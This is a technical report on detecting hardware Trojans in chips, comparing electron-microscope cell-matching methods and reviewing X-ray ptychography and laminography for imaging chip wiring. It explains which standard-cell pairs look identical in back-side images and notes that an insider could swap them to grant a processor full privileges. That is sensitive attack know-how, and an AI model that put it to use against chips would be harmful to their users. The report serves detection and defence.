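Dorschel and colleagues scored the similarity of all pairs of cell types that have the same width but different functions, because a cell of another width would not fit into the same place and a cell with the same function would not change the logic. The table combines these scores with the results of both methods on the 24 replaced cells from 2023.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
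|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity of pairs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with a score of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Score of the tenth most similar pair | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Replaced cells found, 2023 method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Replaced cells found, 2026 method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False positives, 2023 method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False positives, 2026 method | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

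The mean shows that most cells are easy to tell apart, even at 28 nm. But an attacker needs only one pair that looks the same, so the most similar pairs matter more than the mean. In the 28 nm library, five pairs of cells have identical via patterns, and the next five pairs have almost identical ones.

The cells that look alike mostly have opposite outputs. Four of the five identical pairs at 28 nm are an inverter, which reverses a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The fifth is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 if they agree. In the identical pair at 40 nm, one cell supplies a constant 1 and the other a constant 0. Swapping the cells in such a pair reverses a signal without disturbing the surrounding cells.

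"Indistinguishable" here means only that the vias of both cells coincide, within the matching distance, in images taken from the back. Two cells with different functions must still differ in some physical feature. Dorschel and colleagues noticed slight structural differences in some of these pairs, but doubt that these would identify a single cell in a noisy image.

They also expect only limited help from taking the chip apart from the front. The lowest metal layer might reveal the difference in some pairs, such as an inverter and a NOR gate in the 40 nm library, but they expect little or no difference in that layer between the identical XOR and XNOR cells at 90 nm. They base this on the cell designs and did not photograph the layer. Images of every layer would give an inspector more evidence than the 2023 data contain, but nobody has measured how many of these pairs the inspector could then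 tell apart.

### What the new method finds and misses

The via method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the 2023 software had missed, and cut the false positives at 28 nm from 343 to 91. It uses points instead of pictures, and it flags a cell if another type fits it clearly better, whereas the 2023 software flagged a cell that fitted its expected type badly. A spot of dirt makes the fit worse for all types at once, so it seldom triggers a flag under the new rule.

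At 65 nm, however, the false positives rose from six to more than 5,000 because the software mistakes bright specks for vias. Template matching works better on these images because it also uses the trench insulation. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods, but the gain depends on how an inspector combines them. If the inspector examines only the cells that both methods flag, they would find all six replacements on the 65 nm chip with at most six false positives. On the 28 nm chip, they would miss the three replacements that the older software missed. If the inspector examines every cell that either method flags, they would find all 24 replacements but have to examine thousands of false positives at 65 nm.

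The perfect score is also weaker evidence than the result of the blind test. The images had been public for about three years, and Moos, who made the original changes, contributed to the re-analysis.

In a second, much harder experiment, Dorschel and colleagues took the ten most similar pairs of cell types for each node and compared every instance of one type with the reference for the other, as if an attacker had swapped them. They counted how often the software accepted the wrong cell.

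- At 90 nm, the via method was practically unable to tell apart the most similar pair, but missed almost nothing from the second pair onwards. Template matching missed nearly all the exchanges in all ten pairs.
- At 65 nm, the via method missed about 20% or fewer of the exchanges in eight pairs, but around half in the other two.
- At 40 nm, every method failed on the most similar pair. The via method was better than the older methods on the next eight, though it had difficulty with one of them because several other cells have similar patterns.
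- At 28 nm, the via method missed a very large share of the exchanges in the five identical pairs and improved considerably from the sixth pair. The older via matching failed on all ten.

The same software therefore found every replaced cell in one test but could not tell apart the pairs of identical-looking cells in the other. Moos chose the changes in the first test, and since the software found them all, none relied on cells it could not tell apart. An attacker inside the foundry knows the cell library and can look for the pairs that match best, so a detection rate measured on other changes does not apply to this attacker.

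The software cannot distinguish between two cell types that look identical. It can either pass all cells of both types and miss every swap between them, or flag them all. The nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nm occur 9,631 times on the test chip, so flagging them all would add about 9,600 flags to a list that otherwise has 91 false positives. Examining these cells by hand would probably not help, because Dorschel and colleagues think a skilled analyst is unlikely to do better than the software.

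Such an exchange can do serious damage. Working only with layouts and simulation, the team found that swapping three cells at 65 nm, or two at 28 nm, in a small processor gave every program the highest level of access. This change would show up as soon as a test program tried an operation that the processor should forbid. A functional test can therefore catch an alteration that does not show in the images, if someone thinks of the right test.

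Both studies examined only the cell level. For the metal layers above, the best evidence comes from tests of how accurately software traces wires on chips with no planted alterations. Gehrmann and colleagues trained their final model on images from all 14 of their chips. On other images of the same chips, it made 119 errors in 19,088 metal lines, or 0.62%. This is nearly 20 times the rate at which the 2023 software flagged sound cells, so comparing wires would probably produce many more false positives. Some of the 119 may be mistakes in the labels used for scoring, because the team had no layouts and labelled the images semi-automatically. In rare cases, even a person could not tell whether two lines were connected.

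A process that recovers the whole circuit would cover both cells and wires. Lippmann, Bette and colleagues are developing such a process for nodes of 40 nm and below in a project called RESEC, and have demonstrated it on a design with experimental hardware Trojans.

### Designing without look-alike cells

Dorschel and colleagues propose keeping the look-alike cells out of the design. Synthesis software can build the same logic from different cells, and a designer can give it a list of cells to avoid. The list has to include both cells in a look-alike pair. If the designer excluded only the buffer, an attacker could still replace one of the inverters with it, because the foundry has the full library. With both excluded, the design contains no cell that looks like either one, so inserting either would produce a visible difference.

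The team tried this on their 28 nm processor, excluding 72 cells (nine types with eight variants each). The chip area grew by 0.013%, power consumption by 0.022% and signal delay by 0.047%. These increases are negligible, but they come from one small processor running at 50 MHz. A large accelerator runs much faster and needs many inverters and buffers to carry signals over long distances, so its designers would have to measure them again for that chip.

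Avoiding only the identical pairs is also not enough. The 65 nm library has no pair with a score of 1, so this rule would exclude nothing there, although the software missed about half the exchanges in two of its pairs. Five further pairs at 28 nm score 0.99, and telling them apart can depend on a single via. A stricter limit on similarity makes the inspection more reliable but leaves the designer with fewer cells. The right limit depends on image quality, so the designer would need to know before manufacture how good a laboratory's images of the chip will be.

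A foundry could solve the problem for all its customers by requiring that no two cells in a library share a via pattern. Dorschel and colleagues call for such a rule, preferably with a minimum difference between patterns. Such a rule would not help with chips already made from an ordinary library, but an inspector can still count the cells on them that belong to look-alike pairs and report those cells as unverified.

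### Does the result carry over to 5 nm?

Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even harder to tell apart at more advanced nodes. They argue that the vote among 50 images removes most of the noise, yet cells at 28 nm still look more alike. They attribute this to the more regular structure of tightly packed cells. This is plausible because a smaller, more regular cell has fewer places for a via and so fewer possible patterns.

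The data only modestly support a trend. From 90 to 40 nm, the smallest features shrink by roughly half, but the mean similarity hardly changes, and the number of identical pairs goes from one to none and back to one. The whole increase occurs between 40 and 28 nm, and each node is represented by only one library. Libraries for the same node can differ, and the published data don't include the makers of these four, so the 28 nm result may partly reflect the habits of one group of designers. Dorschel and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a 55 nm library that found many similar cells but no indistinguishable via patterns.

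All the images also came from one study, which imaged the chips only from the back. A laboratory with a cleaner room and a microscope designed for chips would probably have produced better images at 28 nm. If low contrast hid the same faint vias in all 50 images, some of the five identical pairs might be distinguishable after all. The team's manual check could not reveal such an error because it compared the references with the same images. Comparing the references with via positions from the foundry's own drawings of the cells could reveal it.

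The four test chips have flat transistors. Transistors at 5 nm are smaller and have fins, which the gas used to open a chip from the back can etch away. Dorschel and colleagues expect their method to work on newer chips if the vias still identify the cell and remain clearly visible in the images, but neither condition has been tested at 5 nm in this work. The 28 nm figures therefore cannot serve as an estimate or a best case for detection rates on an accelerator.

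A chip designer could check the first condition without a microscope, because the similarity score needs only the positions of the vias, which can come from a drawing. With access to the internal layout of TSMC's 5 nm cells, the designer could calculate how many pairs look alike and exclude them before ordering any chips. Testing whether a laboratory could then locate the vias reliably enough would still require images of a real 5 nm chip and a blind test like the one in 2023, with changes chosen by someone who knows which cells look alike.

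## How do X-rays image the inside of a chip?

Taking a chip apart causes many of the faults in electron-microscope images. X-rays of a few thousand electronvolts (keV) pass through the whole stack of wiring, so an inspector can image every layer while it is still in place.

These X-rays have a short enough wavelength to resolve a chip's finest wires. At 6.2 keV, the energy used in several of the experiments below, the wavelength is 0.2 nm, while the finest wires in "3 nm" chips are about 11.5 nm wide. The difficulty is making a suitable lens. Holler and Guizar-Sicairos, physicists at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, explain in *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging* that X-rays penetrate deeply because they interact weakly with matter, which also makes it hard to build a lens that bends them strongly. Commercial laboratory X-ray scanners typically resolve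 300 nm to 1 µm, according to Fonseca and colleagues.

The sharpest X-ray images of chips come from ptychography, which computes an image from many overlapping diffraction patterns instead of forming it with a lens. According to *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, the physicist W. Hoppe originally proposed the idea for electron microscopes.

### Computing a picture from diffraction patterns

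Ptychography needs a coherent beam, in which the waves stay in step across the beam's width. Such beams usually come from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator in which electrons emit X-rays as they travel around bends. The Paul Scherrer Institute runs one called the Swiss Light Source. A lens in front of the sample narrows the beam to a spot, which can be much wider than the details of interest because the lens does not form the image.

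*State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy for Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe, 2021) describes an early two-dimensional scan of a 110 nm chip. The X-ray spot was 10 µm wide, and the chip moved by about 3.5 µm between exposures, so each spot overlapped its neighbours. In 70 minutes, a detector 7.2 m behind the chip recorded almost 12,000 diffraction patterns, which covered an area of 500 by 290 µm. The computed image had a resolution of 40 nm, 250 times finer than the spot.

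This figure is a half-period resolution, so the image can just separate lines 40 nm wide with 40 nm gaps between them. The Paul Scherrer group quotes its results this way.

A diffraction pattern forms because waves scattered by different parts of the chip interfere at the detector. Finer details scatter the X-rays to wider angles. For lines and gaps each of width d, the angle is about λ/2d, where λ is the wavelength. In the example above, details of 40 nm scatter X-rays to 18 mm from the centre of the detector. Details of 4 nm would scatter them to 18 cm, where very few photons arrive. The resolution therefore depends on how far from the centre the detector can still pick up a usable signal. It also depends on how accurately the position of the sample is known.

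The detector counts photons, which gives the square of the X-ray wave's amplitude (the height of its crests) but not its phase (where the crests are at a given moment). Without the phase, nobody can work out the chip's structure directly from the pattern, because many different objects could produce the same pattern.

The overlap makes up for this loss. Every point on the chip contributes to several patterns, and an object that fits one of them by accident is unlikely to fit the others too. The software searches for a description of the chip that fits them all, using this model:

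I_j(q) = |F[P(r) · O(r − r_j)]|²

I_j(q) is the number of photons at point q of the detector when the sample is at position r_j. P describes the beam, and O describes how each point of the chip weakens and delays the wave. F is the Fourier transform, which converts the wave as it leaves the chip into the wave at the detector. The experiment supplies the patterns and positions, and the software has to find both P and O. It proceeds as follows:

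1. It starts with a rough guess of the beam and the chip, for example a chip with no features at all.
2. For one position, it calculates the wave that would reach the detector, with its amplitude and phase.
3. It replaces the calculated amplitude at every pixel with the square root of the measured photon count, but keeps the calculated phase.
4. It transforms this corrected wave back to the chip and adjusts O and P to fit it better.
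5. It moves on to an overlapping position, where part of the chip now already carries the correction, and continues until the calculated patterns agree with the measured ones.

Some programs instead correct all positions at once. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* that this usually takes much more memory, so they correct the positions one at a time.

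The result is two images, one showing how strongly each point absorbs the X-rays and the other showing how much it delays them. The delay image is usually more useful. *Three dimensions, two microscopes, one code* (Du, Nashed and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical value of about 10⁻⁴ for the coefficient that determines delay, and the coefficient for absorption is ten to a hundred times smaller. Even so, 4 nm of such material shifts a 6.2 keV wave by only 0.2% of a cycle, so the software needs many photons to detect the shift.

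### From flat pictures to a volume

A single ptychographic picture superimposes all the layers of the chip. To separate the layers, tomography takes pictures from many directions and computes the volume that is consistent with all of the pictures. In ordinary tomography, the sample turns through 180° around an axis at right angles to the beam. Finer detail requires more directions. The usual rule, the Crowther criterion, is that a cylinder of diameter D needs about πD/(2d) pictures for a half-period resolution d, or about 1,000 for a 10 µm cylinder at 15 nm and 2,000 for a 5 µm cylinder at 4 nm.

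A cylinder suits this method because it is equally thick from every side, but a chip is flat. *LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) gives the length of the beam's path through a plate of thickness t as t/cos α, where α is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the plate. The path is twice the thickness at 60° and almost six times the thickness at 80°. With the chip edge-on, the beam would have to pass through millimetres of silicon. The operator therefore has to leave out the largest angles, so the volume lacks the information from those angles.

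Laminography reduces this loss by tilting the axis of rotation. The chip lies flat on a turntable, and the beam passes through it at a slant. In the LamNI instrument at the Swiss Light Source, the angle between beam and axis is 61°, so the beam's path through the chip is always about 2.1 times the chip's thickness. The pictures are therefore all of similar quality. The chip has to turn through a full 360° because pictures from opposite sides are no longer mirror images of each other.

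Some information is still missing, because each picture shows only how the chip varies at right angles to the beam. To show exactly where a metal layer ends and the insulator above it begins, the beam would have to run along the layer, which never happens in laminography. In the Fourier transform, the missing information fills a cone around the vertical axis, which at 61° contains about 13% of all directions. Ordinary tomography of a flat chip, stopping at the same slant, would miss a wedge containing about 32%.

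The resulting image is sharper horizontally than vertically. The supplement to Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues' *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* compares vertical slices of the same regions imaged by tomography of a pillar and by laminography. The team filled in the missing cone by limiting which materials the volume could contain and favouring volumes with few abrupt changes. This improved the image, but the vertical resolution remained worse than the horizontal.

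The missing cone also produces streaks. *Laminography as a tool for imaging large-size samples with high resolution* reports a simulation on an artificial chip in which streaks spread from the bright metal into the uniform material around it. They were most visible when the rotation axis was tilted 40° or 50° from its position in ordinary tomography, and the study recommends tilts of no more than 30°. LamNI's tilt, measured the same way, is 29°.

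For someone tracing a circuit, vertical blur matters most where two layers are close together, because the vias between them determine what connects to what. The blur affects a wide horizontal boundary more than a small gap at the end of a via, because the gap also varies sideways and so shows up to some extent in the slanted pictures.

Knowledge of the chip can replace some of the missing measurements. In *Chip Scan* (2020), Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues suggest using the layered structure of chips, and even the design files, to reduce the number of pictures needed. Assuming a layered structure is fairly safe, since every chip has one. Using the design files is riskier when the goal is to verify the chip, because it could hide an alteration. Software that repairs an electron-microscope image from the layout carries the same risk.

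### Depth of field and dose

Two physical limits become much tighter as the resolution improves. One is the depth of field, the range of depths over which everything is in focus in the same picture. Tomography usually treats each picture as a shadow, in which the beam passes through the chip in straight lines. In reality, the wave spreads out after every feature it meets. In a thick sample, a wire near the front has therefore blurred slightly by the time the wave reaches the back. Du and colleagues give the depth over which this blurring is negligible as:

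depth of field = (2/0.61²) · δ²/λ ≈ 5.4 δ²/λ

Here δ is the resolution. At a resolution of 1 µm and an energy of 25 keV, the depth of field is 11 cm, so it can be ignored. At 20 nm and 6.2 keV, it is 11 µm, still more than the thickness of a chip's wiring. At 4 nm and the same energy, it is only 0.43 µm, while the wiring above the transistors is several micrometres thick.

The other limit is the dose, the X-ray energy the sample has to absorb. The number of photons that strike a cube of side d inside the chip is proportional to the cube's area, d². The delay the cube adds to the wave is proportional to its thickness, d, and the share of photons it scatters is proportional to the square of this delay, or d². For smaller cubes, the number of photons that carry information about the cube therefore falls in proportion to d⁴, and the beam has to be stronger by the same factor to keep the picture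 equally clear.

*Chip Scan* implies the same fourth-power rule. It predicts that ten thousand times as many coherent X-rays would improve the resolution from 19 nm to 2 nm in the same measuring time. The table applies both rules at 6.2 keV.

| Resolution | Depth of field | Dose compared with 19 nm |
|---|---|---|
| 19 nm | 9.7 µm | 1 |
| 15 nm | 6.0 µm | 2.6 |
| 8 nm | 1.7 µm | 32 |
| 4 nm | 0.43 µm | about 500 |
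| 2 nm | 0.11 µm | about 8,100 |

The fourth-power rule applies when a shortage of photons limits the image. If the sample or the beam is shaking, more photons will not help, and stopping the shaking can improve the resolution faster than the rule suggests. Reconstruction software still cannot produce an image without photons.

Higher-energy X-rays give a greater depth of field, but the scan needs more photons. Doubling the energy from 6.2 to 12.4 keV halves the wavelength, which doubles the depth of field. It also halves the delay a material causes in the wave, except near energies at which the material absorbs strongly, so the scan needs about four times as many photons to produce the same image.

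### From 15 nm to 4 nm at the Swiss Light Source

In 2017 the group at the Paul Scherrer Institute published three-dimensional images of pieces of two chips, each about 10 µm across. One was a detector chip designed at the institute, and the other was an Intel processor, a Pentium G3260 made in a 22 nm process with fin-shaped transistors. The resolution was 14.6 nm in all directions. According to the institute's *3-D X-ray imaging makes the finest details of a computer chip visible*, the narrowest lines shown were around 45 nm wide and the transistors were 34 nm high. The group could follow individual connections through the volume, but said its equipment could not image an entire chip.

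Building an instrument for flat samples took about 15 months. Its stage can reach any part of a 12 by 12 mm area, and lasers measure the sample's position relative to the lens. When the stage holds still, this position varies by about 1 nm. In a test on a chip, the software found larger errors of about 4 nm at the individual scan points and corrected them during reconstruction.

The group tested the instrument on a 16 nm logic chip and published the results in 2019. An overview scan of 300 by 300 µm took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nm. A detailed scan of a circle 40 µm in diameter then took 60 hours at a resolution of 19 nm. For the detailed scan, the instrument recorded 485 diffraction patterns at each of 2,872 angles, about 1.4 million in all. An inspector can use the overview to choose which area to scan in detail, without moving the chip to another machine.

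Holler and Guizar-Sicairos give an example from this experiment of why the third dimension matters. They had marked the region of interest with a small cross that contained platinum on top of the chip. The cross didn't appear in any of the flat pictures because its contrast was too weak to stand out from all the layers beneath it. A few days after the measurement, they found it in a slice of the computed volume, where the software had separated the layers.

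By the fourth-power rule, repeating the 60-hour scan at 4 nm with the same beam would take about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years. The group's next record, published in 2024, reached a resolution of 4 nm in three dimensions, but on a much smaller sample, a piece of a commercial 7 nm chip less than 5 µm in diameter. Data collection took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

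Before that, the resolution had hardly improved since 2017, despite better equipment and software. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that the group found the reason when they shortened the exposures. The diffraction patterns became sharper, which meant that the beam was moving and had blurred the patterns during long exposures. *High-resolution resolution X-ray tomography via burst ptychography*, by Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, reports instabilities with an amplitude of 20 nm, five times the target resolution.

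The group's solution, burst ptychography, takes many exposures of a few milliseconds at every position, because a single short exposure contains too few photons. The software works out where the beam was during each exposure and adds together those with the same beam position. This collects as many photons as one long exposure but keeps the patterns sharp. An older method, mixed-state ptychography, estimates the movement from a single blurred pattern. When Aidukas and colleagues used both methods on a chip, the burst images were clearly better.

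Besides the wobble, the group had to deal with a shallow depth of field. At a resolution of 4 nm it is 0.43 µm, and the sample was up to ten or more times as thick. The usual way of combining the pictures treats each one as a shadow and spreads it back through the volume along straight lines. The group instead used filtered back-propagation, which calculates how the wave would have looked at each depth, in effect refocusing the picture there before adding it to the volume. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) state in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that this extends the depth of field at least tenfold, even for chips, whose metal scatters strongly.

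Back-propagation is simpler than the main alternative, the multislice method. In that method, the software divides the sample into thin slices, calculates how the first slice changes the wave and how the wave travels to the next slice, and repeats this until the wave leaves the sample. This also accounts for X-rays that scatter more than once. Du and colleagues use slices as thin as a single pixel and adjust the whole volume until the calculated patterns match the measured ones. This takes much more computation.

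The extra depth has so far been enough for a narrow pillar. A flat chip is more demanding because the beam crosses it at a slant. If the wiring is 4 µm thick, the path through it at 61° is about 8 µm, or 19 times the depth of field at 4 nm. Back-propagation is reported to extend the depth of field "at least tenfold", so it is unclear whether it would still work at that thickness. The group has achieved 4 nm resolution on a pillar and 19 nm on a flat chip.

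A resolution of 4 nm should be enough to tell whether a wire is present and where it goes. TSMC's 7 nm process has a smallest metal pitch of 40 nm, so if lines and gaps are equally wide, a line's width is about five times the resolution. At N3E, with lines of 11.5 nm, it would be just under three times. A 4 nm resolution leaves little margin for measuring small changes in width, or for the narrowest gaps, such as the 6 nm between some wires in the Samsung processor that James described. The fins at 7 nm are only 6 nm wide, and silicon stands out less from the surrounding insulator than copper does.

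The Swiss Light Source has since been upgraded. *SLS-2* predicted that the coherent part of the beam would become about 40 times stronger at these energies, and Physics Today concluded that the 40-hour scan could in theory take one hour. If the group instead used the whole increase to improve the resolution, it would go from 4 nm to about 1.6 nm under the fourth-power rule. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) reports that the chip-imaging beamline now has entirely new optics and a fast shutter to cope with the expected X-ray power.

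*Chip Scan* made a more ambitious forecast. Its factor of ten thousand combines a hundredfold brighter source, a tenfold gain from using a wider range of wavelengths and another tenfold gain from replacing the lens with mirrors. The paper identified no fundamental barrier to a resolution below 2 nm. However, the forecast covers only the supply of photons, and other problems can hold back the resolution for years, as the wobbling beam did.

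### Sub-10 nm results elsewhere

Other groups also report resolutions below 10 nm, but many of these figures are for two-dimensional images or test patterns. Dong and colleagues achieved better than 8 nm at a new Chinese synchrotron, the High Energy Photon Source, in a two-dimensional image of a Siemens star, a standard test chart of spokes that narrow towards the centre. The chart is thin and has a known shape, which makes it a good test of a microscope, but it lacks the overlapping layers that make a chip difficult to image. The use of mirrors to focus the beam at this resolution is new. Mirrors focus X-rays of different energies equally well and lose few of them, which should make more photons available for imaging.

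In *Soft X-ray Ptychography with SOPHIE*, Butcher, Finizio and colleagues (2025) report a resolution better than 5 nm at another station of the Swiss Light Source, using low-energy (soft) X-rays of 706 electronvolts. Soft X-rays give stronger contrast, but according to Dong and colleagues they typically penetrate only hundreds of nanometres. A chip's wiring alone is thicker than that, so the laboratory would have to cut the chip into thin sheets first.

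The Department of Energy's *One Day's Work in an Hour* (2026) describes an X-ray microscope at the American synchrotron NSLS-II that produces a full three-dimensional image in about an hour instead of a day. In its first tests on a microelectronics sample, it reached a resolution of roughly 6 nm in two dimensions but just under 20 nm in three. A three-dimensional image combines many pictures taken from different angles, and it blurs if the pictures are misaligned or the sample changes while they are being taken.

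At PETRA III, a synchrotron in Hamburg, researchers made a three-dimensional scan of a commercial chip, a 40 nm microcontroller from STMicroelectronics. *BeST* (2026) reports that they took 2,116 diffraction patterns at each angle and reconstructed the volume with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 8.8 nm. Voxels this small do not guarantee a resolution below 10 nm, because the resolution can be coarser than the voxel size. In the Swiss laminography of 2019, the voxels measured 13 nm and the resolution was 19 nm.

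*Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* demonstrates laminography of a chip at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, which has also had an upgrade. The lens-based microscope captures its whole field of view at once, without scanning a spot across the sample. Of the results described here, only the Swiss one from 2024 combines a real chip, three dimensions and a demonstrated resolution below 10 nm.

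All of these machines are large shared facilities, and a company has to apply for time on them. Fonseca and colleagues built a laboratory alternative with a compact source. They scanned about 1,200 µm³ of a chip made at the 130 nm node in just over ten hours, and their analysis suggests that less than two hours would have been enough for a similar image. The resolution was fine enough to show 160 nm features. They expect synchrotrons always to be faster and have better resolution, so an inspector still needs a synchrotron for the finest layers of a modern chip.

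### What "non-destructive" means

Publications about these experiments often call the method non-destructive. The 2017 paper is titled *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), from the university of one of the co-authors, says the updated technique would image chips non-destructively to ensure that nobody has altered them.

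In both experiments the group destroyed the chip to prepare the sample, although the X-ray measurement itself may leave the sample intact. In 2017 they cut out small pieces to examine, and in 2024 they used a focused ion beam to cut out a pillar less than 5 µm across, which they put on a pin. Holler and Guizar-Sicairos call the measurement non-destructive but the preparation destructive, and add that the experimenter has to choose the region before seeing it in X-rays. This seriously restricts an inspector who is looking for a Trojan and doesn't know where it is.

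Laminography comes closer to being non-destructive. Gabriel Aeppli of the Paul Scherrer Institute told the journal Engineering that "you don't have to slice the chip to examine it", and the chip imaged in 2019 kept its full area of 2.5 by 2.5 mm. But the group had to polish the silicon underneath it down to 20 µm, because about 30 µm of silicon absorbs three-fifths of a 6.2 keV beam. At LamNI's slant, the path through 20 µm of silicon is 41 µm long, and a little over a quarter of the beam gets through. Practically none would get through the several hundred micrometres of silicon on an ordinary die.

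A chip can still work after being thinned, since memory manufacturers stack working dies that are only a few tens of micrometres thick. But the laboratory has to remove the chip from its package and polish it without cracking it, and the owner would have to repackage it before use. Higher-energy X-rays could pass through thicker silicon, up to about 500 µm for X-rays above 5 keV, according to Dong and colleagues. But at these energies the wiring delays the wave less, so the scan needs more photons.

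X-rays also deposit energy in the sample, and at high doses the material may shrink or warp. This limits the dose, and because the required dose rises with the fourth power of the resolution, a modest improvement in resolution can use up a large margin below that limit. The Department of Energy calls radiation damage a particular concern for large, delicate samples such as chips. *Chip Scan* reports that flat samples were significantly more stable than isolated pillars, and that the reconstruction can account for small deformations during a scan. Silicon and metals also withstand radiation much better than biological tissue, which many groups image with the same technique.

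Aidukas and colleagues are working on ways to lower the dose. Because a chip has flat layers and its lines mostly run in a few fixed directions, images from some angles contain more information than others. The group wants to adjust the measurement to each angle, which would lower the dose and save time.

A chip may not work after an X-ray scan even if its structure is undamaged. X-rays can leave electric charge trapped in the insulation around a transistor, which changes the voltage at which the transistor switches but doesn't show up in an image. The Paul Scherrer Institute said that its 2017 sample remained undamaged, but the sample was a fragment of a processor that nobody could have switched on. Imaging a chip while it operates is a future possibility, according to Aidukas and colleagues. Until someone has tested chips electrically before and after a high-resolution scan, a customer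 should not assume that a scanned chip is fit for use.

Despite these reservations, X-rays have an advantage over delayering because the sample still exists after the scan. A laboratory can repeat the measurement at a finer resolution or check a suspicious spot with an electron microscope.

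## What was IARPA's RAVEN programme for, and have X-ray images been tested against real designs?

RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics) was a research programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It paid for the full-chip delayering at 10 nm described earlier and for an X-ray microscope small enough for an ordinary laboratory, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built with Sandia National Laboratories.

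Szypryt, Bennett and colleagues (2022) acknowledge RAVEN's support in *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography*. They want tomographic images of chips for developing manufacturing processes, analysing defects and checking that chips from outside suppliers contain no unwanted structures. They do not say how large a chip IARPA wanted imaged, at which node or how fast, so readers cannot judge from their paper whether RAVEN met its goals. Fonseca and colleagues used the microscope for their 2026 work with money from a different sponsor, the CHIPS Metrology Program, which is part of the US government's support for chip manufacturing.

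### One wiring layer against its layout

In 2020, Holler and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute and the University of Southern California published *Chip Scan*, an early comparison between an X-ray image and a layout. They used laminography images of a 16 nm logic chip and examined M1, a layer of wiring close to the transistors.

A metal layer is never perfectly level in the computed volume, and a single flat slice would pass through M1 in some places and miss it in others, so the team's software cut along a surface made of flat pieces at slightly different heights. It then used a brightness threshold to turn the greys into black and white, and cleaned up the result. The team compared this picture with the GDSII file and found that the wires connected as designed.

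In a second test, the team replaced a small part of M1 in the layout file with a fake wiring pattern. Their software found where the file no longer matched the X-ray data. They report that it can detect missing wiring and wrong patterns of various densities.

As in the electron-microscope test of 2023, the team altered the file rather than the silicon. But the 2023 test was blind and measured error rates, whereas *Chip Scan* shows one example and reports no error rates. A fake pattern that fills a whole patch is also much easier to find than one cut wire.

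The comparison covered part of one layer, within a scanned circle 40 µm across. The long parallel lines in the published image are 576 nm apart, which is 30 times the resolution of the scan. They are probably the power lines that run along the rows of cells. The finer wiring between them is a harder test of the scan.

Using a single layer also avoids laminography's main weakness, its poorer vertical resolution. To recover a whole netlist, the software would have to separate every layer from the next and find all the vias between them. *Chip Scan* fairly describes its result as a first step towards certifying that a chip matches its design.

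### An X-ray microscope for the laboratory

The NIST instrument produces its X-rays a few micrometres from the wires. Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits using a Scanning Electron Microscope*. The instrument, now called MINT, grew out of an earlier concept called NSENSE, according to *Transition Edge Sensors* (2024). Its footprint is 1.65 by 1.30 m, so it fits into most laboratories.

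An electron microscope fires a focused beam at a platinum film, 100 nm thick, on the back of the chip. The platinum emits X-rays from a spot about 100 nm across. They spread out through the wiring to a detector on the other side, where each wire casts a shadow. Because the spot is so close to the wires, the shadow is greatly enlarged:

magnification = (distance from spot to detector) / (distance from spot to wire)

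In the first version, these distances were 75 mm and about 10 µm, which gave a magnification of about 7,300. The microscope therefore needs no X-ray lens, and unlike ptychography it needs no coherent beam. It scans the chip by moving it to shift the spot, then tilts the chip and repeats the scan. Software computes a 3D image from the shadows.

Platinum suits copper wiring because the main useful X-rays it emits have an energy of 9.4 keV, just above the energy at which copper begins to absorb much more strongly. The contrast is still low, because 80 nm of copper lets through 98.2% of the X-rays and 80 nm of glass lets through 99.3%. The detector has to count many photons before this difference stands out from random fluctuations.

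Electrons that pass through the platinum also produce X-rays deeper in the sample, from a much wider area, and these would blur the image. The first version filtered them out with transition-edge sensors. Each sensor is a superconducting film held at about 0.13 degrees above absolute zero, on the verge of losing its superconductivity. A photon warms the film slightly and makes the film's electrical resistance jump, and the size of the jump gives the photon's energy. The software can then keep only photons with energies close to those of the X-rays platinum emits.

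The task did not require this much precision. Simulations indicated that 87% of photons between 9.1 and 10.1 keV came from the platinum. For wires of this size, an ordinary X-ray camera with millions of pixels could therefore replace the 240 superconducting sensors, and Nakamura and colleagues estimated that it would be about 850 times faster. Fonseca and colleagues have since installed such a camera and scanned the same circuit again.

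| | First reconstruction | 2026 reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | about 200 usable superconducting sensors | camera with over 4 million pixels |
| Magnification | about 7,000 | about 25,000 |
| Tilt positions | 12 | 7 |
| Photons | 1 billion | over 40 billion |
| Time to collect the data | 210 to 240 hours | just over 10 hours |

Fonseca and colleagues give the earlier time as 240 hours in one place and 210 in another. The gain is roughly 800-fold, from 40 times as many photons in about a twentieth of the time, which is close to the estimate. The new image covers about 1,200 µm³ at a resolution of 75 to 80 nm, and the smallest wires in this 130 nm chip are 160 nm wide.

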